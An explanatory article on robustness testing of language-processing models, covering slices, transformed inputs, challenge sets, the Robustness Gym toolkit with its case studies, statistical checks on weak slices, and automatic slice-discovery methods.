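# Slices, Transformed Inputs and Challenge Sets for Testing the Robustness of Language-Processing Models

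## What does a single test score hide?

Robustness testing in natural language processing checks whether a model that reads or writes text still works when its input changes, for example when someone words a question differently, or when the text is of a rare kind or newer than anything in the training data. It supplements a much simpler test, in which researchers train a model on most of a dataset and test it on the remaining examples, called the held-out test set. These examples come from the same source as the training data, but the model has not seen them, so memorised answers do not help.

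The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a typical case. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The standard is what an ordinary reader would infer, which is looser than logical proof. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The caption became the premise and each new sentence a hypothesis. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting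 on a couch" (contradiction). The training set has 550,152 pairs and the test set has 10,000, with no caption in both. A model's accuracy is the share of test items it answers correctly.

A test like this estimates how often the model will be right on further examples of the same kind, in the same proportions. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robustness Gym* that the estimate holds if later inputs follow the same distribution as the training data, and is too high if that distribution has since changed. The dependence on proportions is easier to forget, and it causes problems even when the distribution stays the same.

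### An average over uneven inputs

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items and a model gets 920 of them right, or 92%. Fifty of the items contain a negation, and of those the model gets only 20 right, or 40%. That leaves 900 correct answers among the other 950 items, or 94.7%. The overall score is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the size of each group:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 94.7% = 92%

If the model handled negation as well as everything else, it would score 94.7%. Failing on more than half of the negated inputs therefore lowers its score by 2.7 points, which looks like the ordinary gap between two decent models. If it got every negated input wrong, it would still score 90%.

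The weights in that sum come from the test set, and they may be quite different for a user's inputs. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts showing negation in over 28% of sentences in English books, 27% in conversations and roughly 9% in Wikipedia. If 28% of the test items contained a negation, the same model with the same two accuracies would score about 79%. This is only an illustration, since the counts are of sentences rather than test items. Datasets tend to contain too little negation, which raises the score of a model like this one. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examined eight popular corpora and found negation in 0.8% to 16% of sentences in seven of them, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in general-purpose English.

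Their results also show that scoring one group separately may not be enough. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a text answers a question. Its macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible label equal weight, was 0.93 on items without negation and 0.91 on items with it. They then read the 852 negated items and judged whether deleting the negation would change the right answer. For 97.7% it would not. On the rest, the model scored 0.67. That figure is rough because it comes from only about twenty items, but scores were lower on such items in all five corpora where they could make the comparison.

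Scores can also vary widely by topic. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, an overall score of 54% covered topic scores from 27% to 74%, according to a breakdown cited in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). Two models with the same overall score may fail on entirely different items (*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 2025), so a tie on the leaderboard does not make them interchangeable.

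Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose harmony as a measure of how far to trust a benchmark's average score. They sort the benchmark's items into groups on which the model behaves alike, then weight each group by its share of the items, reducing the weight the further the group's accuracy lies from the overall mean. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it is high when many groups of similar size have accuracy near the mean. It varied widely across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. Pruning near-duplicate items shifted accuracy on low-harmony benchmarks but had little effect on high-harmony ones.

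However, harmony can be low just because the groups differ in size. In the negation example, with negated and other items as the two groups, harmony is 0.08, which is a fair warning. But if the model were equally accurate on both groups, so that the average was not misleading, harmony would still be only 0.29, because one group has 950 items and the other has 50. Uzunoğlu and colleagues want a single number because lists of accuracies are hard to compare across benchmarks, but a list is more useful for finding out what is wrong with a model.

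### Four ways to build a targeted test

To get such a list, testers need slices. A slice is any set of examples scored together, and testers can obtain one in four basic ways.

The easiest way is to **select** existing test items that share a property, which gives a subpopulation like the fifty negated items above. *SciTrek*, a benchmark of numerical questions about long scientific articles, has 132 test items that involve negation. *SciTrek* (2025) reports that seven of thirteen models scored below 5% on these items and none scored above 19%. Negation may not be the only cause, because 94 of the 132 items also require relational reasoning, and no model scored above 6.4% on those. Selected items may share other properties besides the chosen one, and selection is limited to items already in the test set.

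A transformation is a rule for editing an input so that the tester knows how the right answer should change, if at all. For example, the verdict of a film review should stay the same when words are swapped for synonyms. Inserting "not" into a factual question should change the answer. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) negated questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" They measured how often models that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated version. The eight models did so in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna at about 52%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. People rarely ask such negated questions, so these rates are a poor guide to how often users will encounter the fault, but a score on the original questions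 would not reveal it.

The right comparison for a model's score on edited examples is its score on the unedited originals, called the parent set. Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021) edited about 500 examples at a time in *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*. Those 500 may be harder or easier than the full test set, so a comparison with the full set would mix that difference with the effect of the edit. If each question exists in several wordings, testers can also estimate brittleness, the share of the variation in a model's correctness that comes from the wording rather than the difficulty of the question.

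Testers can collect new examples from another source or write their own. Often the aim is to study distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, for instance in topic, source or date. Mille and colleagues collected news articles about Covid-19 for summarisation models whose training data predated the pandemic. A hand-written set can serve a narrower purpose. Goel and colleagues give the example of new film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist.

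**Search for failures.** An adversarial attack is an automated search for an edit that makes one particular model fail. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, give the usual formula. For a model f and an input x, find the x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

An attack searches for the smallest change to an input that flips the model's output. This is straightforward with images, since pixel values vary continuously and distance is easy to define. There is no obvious distance between two sentences, and a word cannot change by a tiny amount, so attacks on text need workarounds. A successful attack can look silly, as in an example from Goel and colleagues where adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of a film review makes the model misclassify it. A transformation applies the same rule to every model,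 whereas an attack searches for whatever breaks the model being tested, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Goel and colleagues call these four approaches "idioms" of evaluation. In the same year, Mille and colleagues adapted the scheme into three categories while building tests for GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics), a benchmark for text generation.

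| Where the examples come from | Example | Goel and colleagues | Mille and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection from the test set | film reviews under 50 words | subpopulation | subpopulation |
| A rule that edits test items | synonyms in place of the original words | transformation | transformation |
| New collection or writing | news about Covid-19 | evaluation set | data shift |
| A search against one model | a nonsense string after a review | attack | no category |

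Mille and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks. They argue that adversarial data tend to mix under-represented inputs with inputs from outside the distribution, and that the results can be arbitrary and unrealistic. They would rather use more examples of real but rare inputs. That seems right for a news summariser, but it is less convincing for a spam filter, because spammers are also searching for inputs that fool it. Security is one of the needs that Goel and colleagues have in mind.

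The label "data shift" can mislead, because the category covers every test set that does not derive from the original one. That includes samples of the training data, which help to detect overfitting but have not shifted. "Distribution shift" is better kept for an actual difference in the data. The four idioms are also a loose classification. Goel and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive, and they count ANLI as an attack, although people, not a program, wrote its NLI examples to fool a model.

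A challenge set is a test set for one ability or suspected weakness, however its makers obtained the examples. An evaluation suite consists of all the challenge sets for one dataset or task. Mille and colleagues produced 80 challenge sets in 12 suites.

### Summaries, and how to score them

NLI suits this kind of testing because each item has one right label. Summarisation is harder to test this way. In XSum, one of the datasets in GEM, the system has to summarise a news article in one sentence. Each article comes with a human-written reference summary for comparison, but a good summary may share few words with it. If an edit to the article changes the system's summary, it is not obvious whether the change was right or whether the new summary is better or worse.

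Researchers therefore rely on metrics, which are automatic scores for generated text. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in the reference. It penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, measures the overlap of words or word sequences and emphasizes how much of the reference the output recovers. BLEURT is a neural model trained on human ratings to predict how well an output conveys the meaning of the reference.

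All three compare the output with the reference and ignore the article. But a summary must also be faithful, meaning that the article supports everything the summary states. If the article and the reference both report that profits fell, a summary with "rose" instead of "fell" can still match every other word of the reference.

### Where the idea came from

Targeted tests predate most of the models they are now used to examine. In 1996, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues described in *TSNLP* a collection of about 5,000 short test items in each of English, French and German, sorted by grammatical phenomenon, such as negation. They kept the vocabulary small and the sentences simple so that only one thing varied at a time. They made ungrammatical items from grammatical ones by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words ("He the boy saw"), which is very close to what is now called a transformation.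 In a trial, a commercial French grammar checker did well on agreement but badly on complementation, which concerns the objects and clauses a word can take.

Hand-built suites then fell out of use for "a hiatus of a couple of decades", according to Belinkov and Glass, who suspect that large-scale statistical evaluation displaced them. Most benchmarks of the period took their examples from text corpora, so each phenomenon appeared about as often as it does in real text, and the benchmarks measured the average case. Neural networks brought hand-built suites back. For example, *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) used English sentences chosen to test points where French grammar differs. By then, neural translation between the two languages was good enough that its remaining faults were hard to see.

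A more worrying reason was that a model could score well by using shortcuts, surface patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in general. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, while always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. Crowd workers who had to write a false sentence had often just added a negation, so words like "nobody" and "never" predicted the label. A held-out test set doesn't protect against this, because the same workers wrote it in the same way.

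## How does Robustness Gym turn a dataset into many separate tests?

In 2020, a tester who wanted all four kinds of slice needed several programs. TextAttack ran adversarial attacks, nlpaug edited text, and CheckList generated new examples from templates, each with its own way of handling data. Goel and colleagues built Robustness Gym, a Python toolkit, to bring these methods together. They had three problems in mind:

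- Testers don't know which of the many possible tests to run.
- Most tools support only one or two kinds of test, so choosing a tool also settles what a tester can examine.
- Testers have no standard way to save, compare and share results.

Goel and colleagues illustrated the last problem with a survey of Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and can describe each one in a free-form template called a model card. On 22 September 2020 they looked for the cards of all 3,301 models on the site and found 2,133. Only 922 of the cards had any content, and only 197, or 6.0% of all the models, had any information about evaluation. The survey measures reporting rather than testing, since a carefully tested model would still be in the other 94% if its developer published nothing. Even developers who had trained models for the same task reported their results in different ways.

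### From raw examples to a report

Robustness Gym first adds side information to the dataset. A component called CachedOperation analyzes every example, such as by parsing its grammar or identifying the people and places in it, and stores the result beside the text. Parsing a large dataset is slow, and storing the parses lets ten slices use them without repeating the work.

Next, a SliceBuilder uses the text and the stored information to make slices. For an attack, it also needs the model so it can test which edits work. An example in the Robustness Gym documentation sorts texts by length into three slices: up to 4 words or punctuation marks, 8 to 12, and the longest fifth of the dataset. The builder returns the slices and a table of ones and zeros that records which examples are in each slice. A text can be in more than one slice or in none, so, unlike in the negation example, the overall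 score is not a simple weighted average of the slice scores.

The user then gathers the slices in a TestBench, which the released package calls DevBench. It has a version number for the user to raise whenever the slices change. It also records the source dataset and the sequence of SliceBuilders that produced each slice. A second team can use this record to rebuild the slices and check that both teams mean the same thing by a term such as "negation". Finally, the toolkit produces a Robustness Report, a chart with one row per slice. Each row shows the model's scores, the number of examples, and the proportions of the correct labels and of the predicted labels.

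Suppose a user wants to check an NLI model for gender bias. Two lines of code are enough to apply the ready-made SliceBuilder `HasPhrase(['her', 'she'])` to the hypotheses in SNLI and select the pairs that contain those pronouns. A low score on these pairs would not be enough to show bias, because they might be harder for some other reason. The user would also need a slice for "he" and "his" for comparison, which the published example leaves out.

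A more experienced user might suspect that the model uses a shortcut and tends to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis are of similar length. No ready-made builder measures this, so the user writes a short function, `len_diff`, that returns the absolute difference between the two lengths in words. The user passes the function to ScoreSubpopulation and asks for the interval from 90% to 100%. The builder scores all the pairs and keeps the tenth with the largest differences, which is about 984 of the 9,840 pairs in the published SNLI report. A model that uses the shortcut should predict entailment too rarely on this slice. The user can check this by comparing the predicted labels with the correct ones, since accuracy alone would not show the direction of the errors.

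Goel and colleagues published a report for BERT, a language model from 2018, after training on SNLI. Some of its rows are:

| Slice | Accuracy | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 90.9% | 9,840 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 90.8% | 109 |
| Negation in the premise | 79.5% | 39 |
| Synonyms substituted | 75.4% | 9,840 |
| Simulated typing errors | 65.8% | 9,140 |

Typing errors lowered the model's accuracy the most. They also made it predict contradiction for 44% of the pairs, when only 33% were contradictions. About 700 pairs are missing from this slice, so its score isn't quite comparable with the score for all pairs. But even if the model had answered every missing pair correctly, its accuracy on the original versions of the remaining pairs would still have been about 90%, so the missing pairs don't explain the drop.

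The negation rows are harder to interpret. With negation in the premise, the model got 31 of 39 pairs right, and four more correct answers would have raised its accuracy from 79% to about 90%. The model's apparent ease with negation in the hypothesis could come from a shortcut, because 61% of those 109 pairs are contradictions, and a model that has learned from SNLI to associate negation with contradiction will usually be right on this slice. Selecting examples from a test set preserves any shortcuts the test set contains. A better test would use only the 43 or so pairs in which the hypothesis has a negation but does not contradict the premise.

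### Choosing what to test

Robustness Gym leaves the choice of slices to the user. Goel and colleagues offer written advice on choosing them, but say they have no "silver bullet". A shorter, peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in 2021, kept the other two problems but dropped the problem of choosing slices.

Robustness Gym advises developers to consider the task first when choosing tests. A well-studied task like NLI has known weaknesses and public test sets to start from, although developers who keep tuning their models on the same public sets will eventually overfit to them. The form of the input also limits which tests are possible. Word overlap, for example, can be tested only if the model receives two texts.

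The tester's goal then narrows the choice of tests. To test whether a model generalises, the tester can use unusual subpopulations, paraphrases or data from another source. To check for bias, the tester can select or edit examples that mention particular groups. For security, as with the spam filter, attacks are the natural choice.

Limited resources may rule out some of these tests. Subpopulations need the least computing because they reuse predictions. If a test set has 10,000 items, the model answers each one once for the ordinary score, and those answers are enough to score 172 subpopulations or a thousand. With four transformations, the model has to answer up to 40,000 new inputs. An attack needs a new answer for every edit it tries. At 50 tries per item, that would be 500,000 answers, and the tester would have to repeat the search for each new model. The order is different for human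 effort. Standard transformations are ready to use, whereas people have to write a new test set, and an expert may have to define a specialised subpopulation.

Goel and colleagues suggest moving from easy tests to hard ones and from large slices to narrow ones. They also recommend keeping old slices to check that a new version of the model hasn't become worse on inputs it used to handle.

### Three hours with a sentiment model

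Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit on a commercial product, Salesforce's Einstein sentiment system, spending three hours with a member of the team behind it. The team member supplied test data and let them send inputs to the model, but they had no access to its internals. They ran everything on a MacBook Pro without a graphics processor.

The team was mainly worried about bias, so the session began with subpopulations containing nine identity-related words. The model did no worse on these than on average, but it did up to 18% worse on some topics. Performance fell by 6% under four transformations that simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on a public sentiment dataset from outside the company. In all, the session covered 172 subpopulations, and Goel and colleagues report that performance "degraded significantly" on 12 of them. They give neither the sizes of these slices nor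 a statistical test, so some of the 12 could be due to chance. VentureBeat reported 16 weak slices when it covered the toolkit's launch.

The study shows that someone who knows the toolkit can check many slices in an afternoon, and that the faults may lie where the team wasn't looking. It is weak evidence that the toolkit is easy to use, because there was only one participant and one of the toolkit's authors operated it while sharing a screen. Six of the nine authors also worked for Salesforce. The participant gave the toolkit top marks for ease of use and likelihood of adoption, but Goel and colleagues don't report whether the team went on to use it. The participant also rated adversarial attacks five out of five for usefulness, although the account of the session doesn't include any.

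### Linking names to the right entries

A second study tested named entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the first "Lincoln" should be linked to the car maker and the second to the city in Nebraska. The study compared commercial services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon with the academic systems Bootleg, WAT and REL. Amazon's service only finds names, so the researchers added a simple string-matching rule to link them.

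The researchers describe their main dataset as 100,000 mentions of entities from 37,492 Wikipedia sentences, but the figures in *Goodwill Hunting*, a later paper on the same study by Goel, Orr and colleagues (2021), cover only about 49,500 mentions. Wikipedia's editors don't link every name, so a system that links an unmarked name may well be right. The researchers therefore measured recall, the percentage of marked mentions that a system linked correctly. They sorted the mentions by how often the entity occurs in Wikipedia.

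| System | All mentions | Common entities | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootleg | 78.7 | 85.1 | 77.2 | 65.2 |
| WAT | 69.2 | 83.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Microsoft | 66.8 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 55.1 |
| REL | 51.2 | 71.6 | 44.3 | 23.6 |
| Amazon | 49.9 | 64.9 | 44.4 | 33.8 |
| Google | 49.2 | 73.3 | 40.4 | 21.6 |

Every system did worse on rare entities. Google and Amazon had similar overall scores, but Google was 8 points ahead on common entities and 12 points behind on rare ones. Rare entities make up only about 8% of the mentions tested, but Goel and colleagues cite work suggesting that most user queries concern them. If so, the overall score greatly overstates how well Google would do on user queries.

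Goel and colleagues conclude that commercial systems lag behind academic ones by more than 10 points. That is true if Bootleg represents the academic systems, but WAT was only 2.4 points ahead of Microsoft, and REL was far behind Microsoft. Bootleg also had an advantage because the slices came from the paper that introduced it, which the researchers acknowledge may partly explain its consistency. Christopher Ré was an author of both the Bootleg and Robustness Gym papers.

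On AIDA, an established benchmark for this task, Robustness Gym also tests a simple rule that always chooses the most popular candidate entry. The rule's macro F1 was 56.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, which was 1.7 points higher than Microsoft's 54.7, the best score among the commercial services. The rule had some advantage because its list of candidates came from Bootleg.

The errors are more informative than the small lead. On sentences about the NBA, the American basketball league, the commercial services scored between 7 and 9 and the popularity rule scored 14, while Bootleg scored 69 and WAT 77. Goel and colleagues infer that the commercial services tend to return the popular entry without properly using the context. This slice has only 99 examples, but the gap is large, and the services also did badly on American football and ice hockey.

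The first paper is inconsistent about which systems are sensitive to capital letters. It names Google and Amazon, but then gives figures for Google and Microsoft and lists Amazon among the stable systems. Google's score fell from 54.1 when all the names in a sentence had capitals to 38.2 when none did. Microsoft's fell from 66.0 to 35.7, and Amazon's only from 54.6 to 49.6. The first mention of Amazon was evidently a slip for Microsoft, and the later paper corrects it.

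The capitalised and uncapitalised groups contain different sentences, so the uncapitalised ones could have been harder. The popularity rule scored about 56 on both groups, which counts against that explanation. Changing only the capitals in a fixed set of sentences would test the effect of capitalisation more directly.

Goel and colleagues also tried to repair one of the faults they found. Bootleg tended to link a name like "England" to the country when the sentence was about the national team. They trained a smaller version of it on Wikipedia sentences and examined a slice of names that followed phrases such as "match against". The model chose a country for 5.8% of them. Wikipedia's labels were wrong for an estimated 5.6% of the names in this slice, so the model had partly learned the error from its training data. They changed the country labels in the slice to team labels and trained the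 model further. It then chose a country in 4.0% of cases.

This many wrong labels also affect how to read the slice's score, because a model can lose points for correct answers and gain them for wrong answers that match the labels.

### Other tools, and the state of the project

Robustness Gym suits a tester who already has a property in mind, while several other tools are better for exploring. Errudite (2019) lets a user group examples by writing queries, then edit those examples to check a suspected cause of error. Google's Language Interpretability Tool (2020) runs in a browser and helps mainly with individual predictions, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced one. Goel and colleagues, who were promoting Robustness Gym as a rival tool, object that tools built around interactive visualisation can handle only a small number of examples and encourage users to look selectively.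 The objection applies less to Errudite, because its queries cover the whole dataset. In Zeno (2023), the user computes properties of the data in Python, then builds slices and compares models on screen.

Robustness Gym appears to be abandoned, although the front page of its documentation still describes it as "under active development". Its latest release, version 0.1.3, is dated 30 September 2021 on Safety CLI's *Robustnessgym* page. A late 2024 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / robustness-gym/robustness-gym issues and pull requests* page lists open complaints that the package cannot be imported. It also lists an unmerged proposal from Jesse Vig, who helped create the toolkit, to exclude versions of Hugging Face's datasets library after 2.0.0, probably because newer ones had broken the toolkit. In September 2024, Ecosyste.ms' statistics showed no new issues or proposed changes for a year.

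Robustness Gym has no obvious successor. Goel and colleagues mention Meerkat in the package description, but as a companion for loading data. Zeno is the closest of the three tools above because it also scores slices and compares models, but it is a separate project and was not designed as a replacement.

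## How are weak subpopulations found, and how is chance ruled out?

Robustness Gym prints the number of examples beside each slice's score, but the user has to judge whether a low score means anything. A model can handle negation as well as everything else and still do badly on fifty particular negated items, just as a fair coin can land heads 30 times in 50. If a model gets a share p of n items right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on items of that kind is

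$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a tester drew many samples and computed this interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the interval extends about 11 points either way for a slice of 50 items and about 3.5 points for a slice of 500. Halving its width takes four times as many items. A set of about 500 items, the size that Mille and colleagues chose for GEM, can therefore reveal a drop of five points that could not be distinguished from chance on a slice of 50.

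The formula is unreliable when a slice is very small or the accuracy is close to 0 or 100%, so it is better to calculate the probabilities directly in those cases. BERT correctly classified 31 of the 39 SNLI pairs with negation in the premise. If its true accuracy on such pairs were 90.9%, the same as its score on the whole test set, it would get 31 or fewer right about 2% of the time.

### Many slices, many false alarms

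A 2% chance is suggestive for a single slice that the tester chose in advance, but unremarkable for the worst slice in a long report. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the slice were really no different from the rest. Testers commonly call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so about 5% of slices with nothing wrong will also be called significant. Across 172 such slices, that is 8.6 false alarms on average.

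That is not far below the 12 weak slices in the Salesforce study, for which Goel and colleagues report no test. If they had used a one-sided 5% test for drops, and the slices were independent, a system with no weak slices would still show 12 or more significant drops about 15% of the time. With a two-sided test, only about half of the false alarms would be drops, so 12 drops would be hard to attribute to chance. The published count is therefore compatible with either chance or real weaknesses.

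Testers can correct for the number of tests in several ways. Take five slices with the p-values below.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, the tester would report four slices. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and keeps only the first slice. It holds the probability of any false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the r-th of m a limit of 0.05 × r/m. The tester finds the last p-value within its limit, here 0.025, and keeps that slice and every slice ranked before it, three in all. This procedure controls the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices if the tests are independent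 or depend on one another only in certain ways.

The Bonferroni correction is very strict when there are many slices. With 172 tests, the p-value threshold is about 0.0003, and a slice of 50 items would have to score more than 20 points below an overall accuracy of 80% to meet it. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for a tester who is exploring and will check each finding afterwards. With either method, the tester has to count every slice examined, because correcting for only the 12 worst of 172 would leave most of the multiple-testing problem uncorrected.

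### Edited inputs come in pairs

Transformed inputs allow a more sensitive test because each edited item can be compared with its original. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 questions and 76% on edited versions of them. If the tester treats the two sets as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the 4-point drop is only about 1.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.13).

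Now suppose the tester matches each edited question with its original. The model went from right to wrong on 30 questions and from wrong to right on 10. On the other 460, the edit made no difference to whether the answer was correct. If the edit did no harm on balance, the 40 changes should split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

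$$z = \frac{30 - 10}{\sqrt{30 + 10}} \approx 3.2$$

The p-value is now about 0.002. The scores are the same, but the paired test removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others, since both versions of a question share most of that difficulty.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Editing each of 100 questions in five ways gives 500 pairs, but they are not independent, because a model that fails on one version of a question will often fail on the others. A language model that picks its words partly at random may also change its answer even when the question is unedited. Running the original questions twice shows how often that happens.

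### When another property is to blame

A difference in accuracy can be too large to be chance and still not be caused by the property that defines the slice. Suppose a model is right on 90% of short sentences and 70% of long ones, and negation doesn't affect its accuracy. If 80% of the negated sentences are long, compared with 20% of the others, the model will score 74% on the negated sentences and 86% on the rest. This 12-point gap comes entirely from length, which is confounded with negation. A larger sample of the same kind would reproduce the gap and make the tester more confident in the wrong explanation.

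The usual remedy is to compare items that are alike in other respects. Among short sentences the model scores 90% with or without negation, and among long ones 70%, so the gap between negated and other sentences disappears once length is matched. This method needs enough items in every combination of properties, and it can account only for properties that the tester has recorded. Adding or removing the negation in a fixed set of sentences is a more direct test, if the tester can work out the new correct answers.

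In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions about linked tables of staff, projects and renewal codes. Half of the questions took one lookup to get from a project to its code, and half took three. The model got 7.5% of the one-lookup questions wrong and 65% of the three-lookup questions. In a typical error, it returned a vendor's name from the first lookup and never reached the code.

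One slice flagged in the audit by Repantis and colleagues consisted of long chains in tables flattened into running text. Its error rate was 57.5%, against 29.2% for all other questions, because the comparison group contained all the easy short chains. There is no sign that flattening made the long chains harder, since the published figures imply an error rate of 72.5% for long chains in ordinary tables. Four of the other flagged slices also consisted of long chains, and the researchers rightly treat the five as one pattern.

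### Searching for slices automatically

The methods described so far require the tester to name the slices. Slice discovery algorithms instead search for groups of examples on which a model does badly, and they do this in one of two main ways.

The first way to find weak subpopulations is to search combinations of known attributes, such as a text's length, topic or source. The algorithm starts with single attributes and records the size and error rate of each group. It then adds a second condition and a third, which gives groups such as long texts about sport from a forum. Adding a condition never makes a group larger, so once a group is too small, the algorithm can skip all its subgroups. SliceFinder (2019) tests groups for significance during the search, using a method called alpha-investing. The search has a budget of error probability; each test uses some of it, and each discovery restores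 some. SliceLine (2021) stores the attributes as a matrix of ones and zeros, so it can count the examples and errors in many combinations at once with a few matrix operations.

The results are easy to read. For example, one slice SliceLine found in the lookup questions consisted of long chains in which the needed rows were not near the ends of their tables, and the error rate there was 88%. But the number of possible slices grows quickly. Ten yes/no attributes give 1,160 slices with up to three conditions, and at the 5% level about 58 of them would look significant by chance. The search also cannot find a weakness that depends on an unrecorded attribute.

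The second way avoids that limit by using a neural network to turn each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar examples lie close together. An algorithm then looks for regions where errors are concentrated. Domino (2022) fits a mixture of overlapping clusters to the embeddings, the correct labels and the model's predictions together, so that examples in a cluster tend to be alike in both content and type of error. Spotlight (2022) searches for the region where the model's average loss is highest, with a minimum size so that the region doesn't cover only a few high-loss examples. It then repeats the search to find more regions.

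Such a cluster has no name, so someone has to look at its examples and describe what they have in common, and that description may be wrong.

### Can people tell what a slice has in common?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step with photographs and an object-detection model. They showed 15 people 40 slices found by Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, along with random selections of the model's errors for comparison. The participants gave 180 hypotheses about where the model did badly, such as on stop signs in snow.

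Earlier studies had mostly checked only whether the description fitted the slice. Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the model did worse on photographs that matched the description. For each hypothesis, they found up to 40 matching photographs and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same kind of object.

People formed correct hypotheses more often from the algorithms' slices than from random errors, which is good evidence that the algorithms help. But a hypothesis that fitted more of the images in a slice was not significantly more likely to be correct. This makes sense, because a slice may consist entirely of snowy stop signs that the model missed, while the ones it detected are outside the slice. Different people also often described the same slice differently.

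The check is rough, because with 40 photographs and an accuracy of 80%, the interval is about 12 points either way. The study also used images rather than text, but its finding about coherent slices is still a concern for text because the cause isn't specific to images. A tester should treat the description of a discovered slice as a guess and collect new examples that fit it, including ones the model gets right.

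### Asking a person along the way

Active slice discovery involves the person earlier. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts from an error such as GPT-5's answer that Montreal is further north than London. A tester might suspect that the model treats colder places as further north. The algorithm proposes another question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris is going north or south, and a person checks whether the model makes the same kind of mistake. The model wrongly answered "South". After each check, the algorithm updates a classifier that predicts which examples belong to the slice, then chooses the next example for the person to check.

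Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on a public dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, with embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B. The dataset already contained slice labels, which they hid and then revealed one at a time to simulate an annotator. Requesting labels for the examples the classifier was least certain about worked better than requesting them for random or deliberately varied examples. A few hundred labels were enough for slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians. Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad" and "disagree", improved little with fewer than 1,000 labels.

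They report competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the membership labels. On the "disagree" slice, only two of their four set-ups were within that range:

| Input to the classifier | Classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama embeddings | neural network | 85.8% | 250 (2%) |
| Llama embeddings | support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 (28%) |
| Sparse features | neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 (12%) |
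| Sparse features | support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 (8%) |

The sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. The best result also needed careful tuning, which requires labelled data.

Accuracy is a poor measure here unless the reader knows how common the slice is. If 80% of comments were outside it, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80%. More importantly, the experiment measures how easily a classifier can learn a slice that people had already defined. That would be useful to a tester who already suspects a weakness, but it does not yet show that the method finds weaknesses nobody had thought of.

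### Comparing two language models

Most slice discovery methods need correct answers to identify errors. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead compares how well two language models predict the same text. For each word in about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other writing, it combines an embedding of the word in context with the probability that each model gave to that word. A sparse autoencoder then breaks these lists of numbers down into 3,000 features. The 768 numbers in the embedding would otherwise swamp the two probabilities, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale up the probabilities until they account for 70% of the total magnitude.

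For each feature, BehaviorBox collects the words that activate it most strongly, up to 50. It keeps the feature only if the two models differ clearly on those words, for instance by a median probability difference of more than 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a label for each group, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were", and Tjuatja and Neubig correct or discard the labels that don't fit.

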